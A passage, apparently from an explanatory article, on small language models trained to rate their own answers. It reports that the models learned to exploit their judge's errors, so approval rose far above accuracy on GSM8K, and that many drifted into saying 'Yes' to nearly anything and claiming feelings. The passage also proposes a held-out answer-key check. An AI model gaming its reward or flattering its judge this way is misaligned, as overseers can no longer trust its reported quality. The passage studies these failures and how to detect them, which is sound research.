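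Zhong calls the work a toy project and left most design choices untested. The untrained model always denied having feelings or being conscious, while many trained models said otherwise. Those claims need particular care because many of the models making them had also started answering "Yes" to almost any question. The runs show how far a small model can drift when trained only on its own ratings, but a larger model with a rubric might behave differently.

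### Safeguards in the larger systems

DeepSeek and Moonshot had safeguards that most of these experiments lacked. They would have checked GSM8K answers with rules and answer keys instead of a judge, and both companies gave their judges rubrics and trained them to judge. Zhou's judge got no such training. Showing it which of its accepted answers were wrong would have targeted the errors that the policy was learning to exploit.

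The experiments also used far smaller models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Size may help, but the results show little sign of it within that range. After training, the gap between approval and accuracy on a sample of 128 GSM8K questions was 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 53 points for Qwen3-14B. The larger model's gap was smaller mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

A developer could also use the hidden answer key to detect when the judge is becoming unreliable. The developer would keep about a thousand problems with known answers out of all training, have the model solve them and judge its own solutions every few hundred steps, and compare the share it approves with the share that are correct. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, the judge has probably become unreliable on other tasks too. A steady gap is weaker evidence that the judge is still reliable on those tasks,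 because the check covers only problems with known answers.
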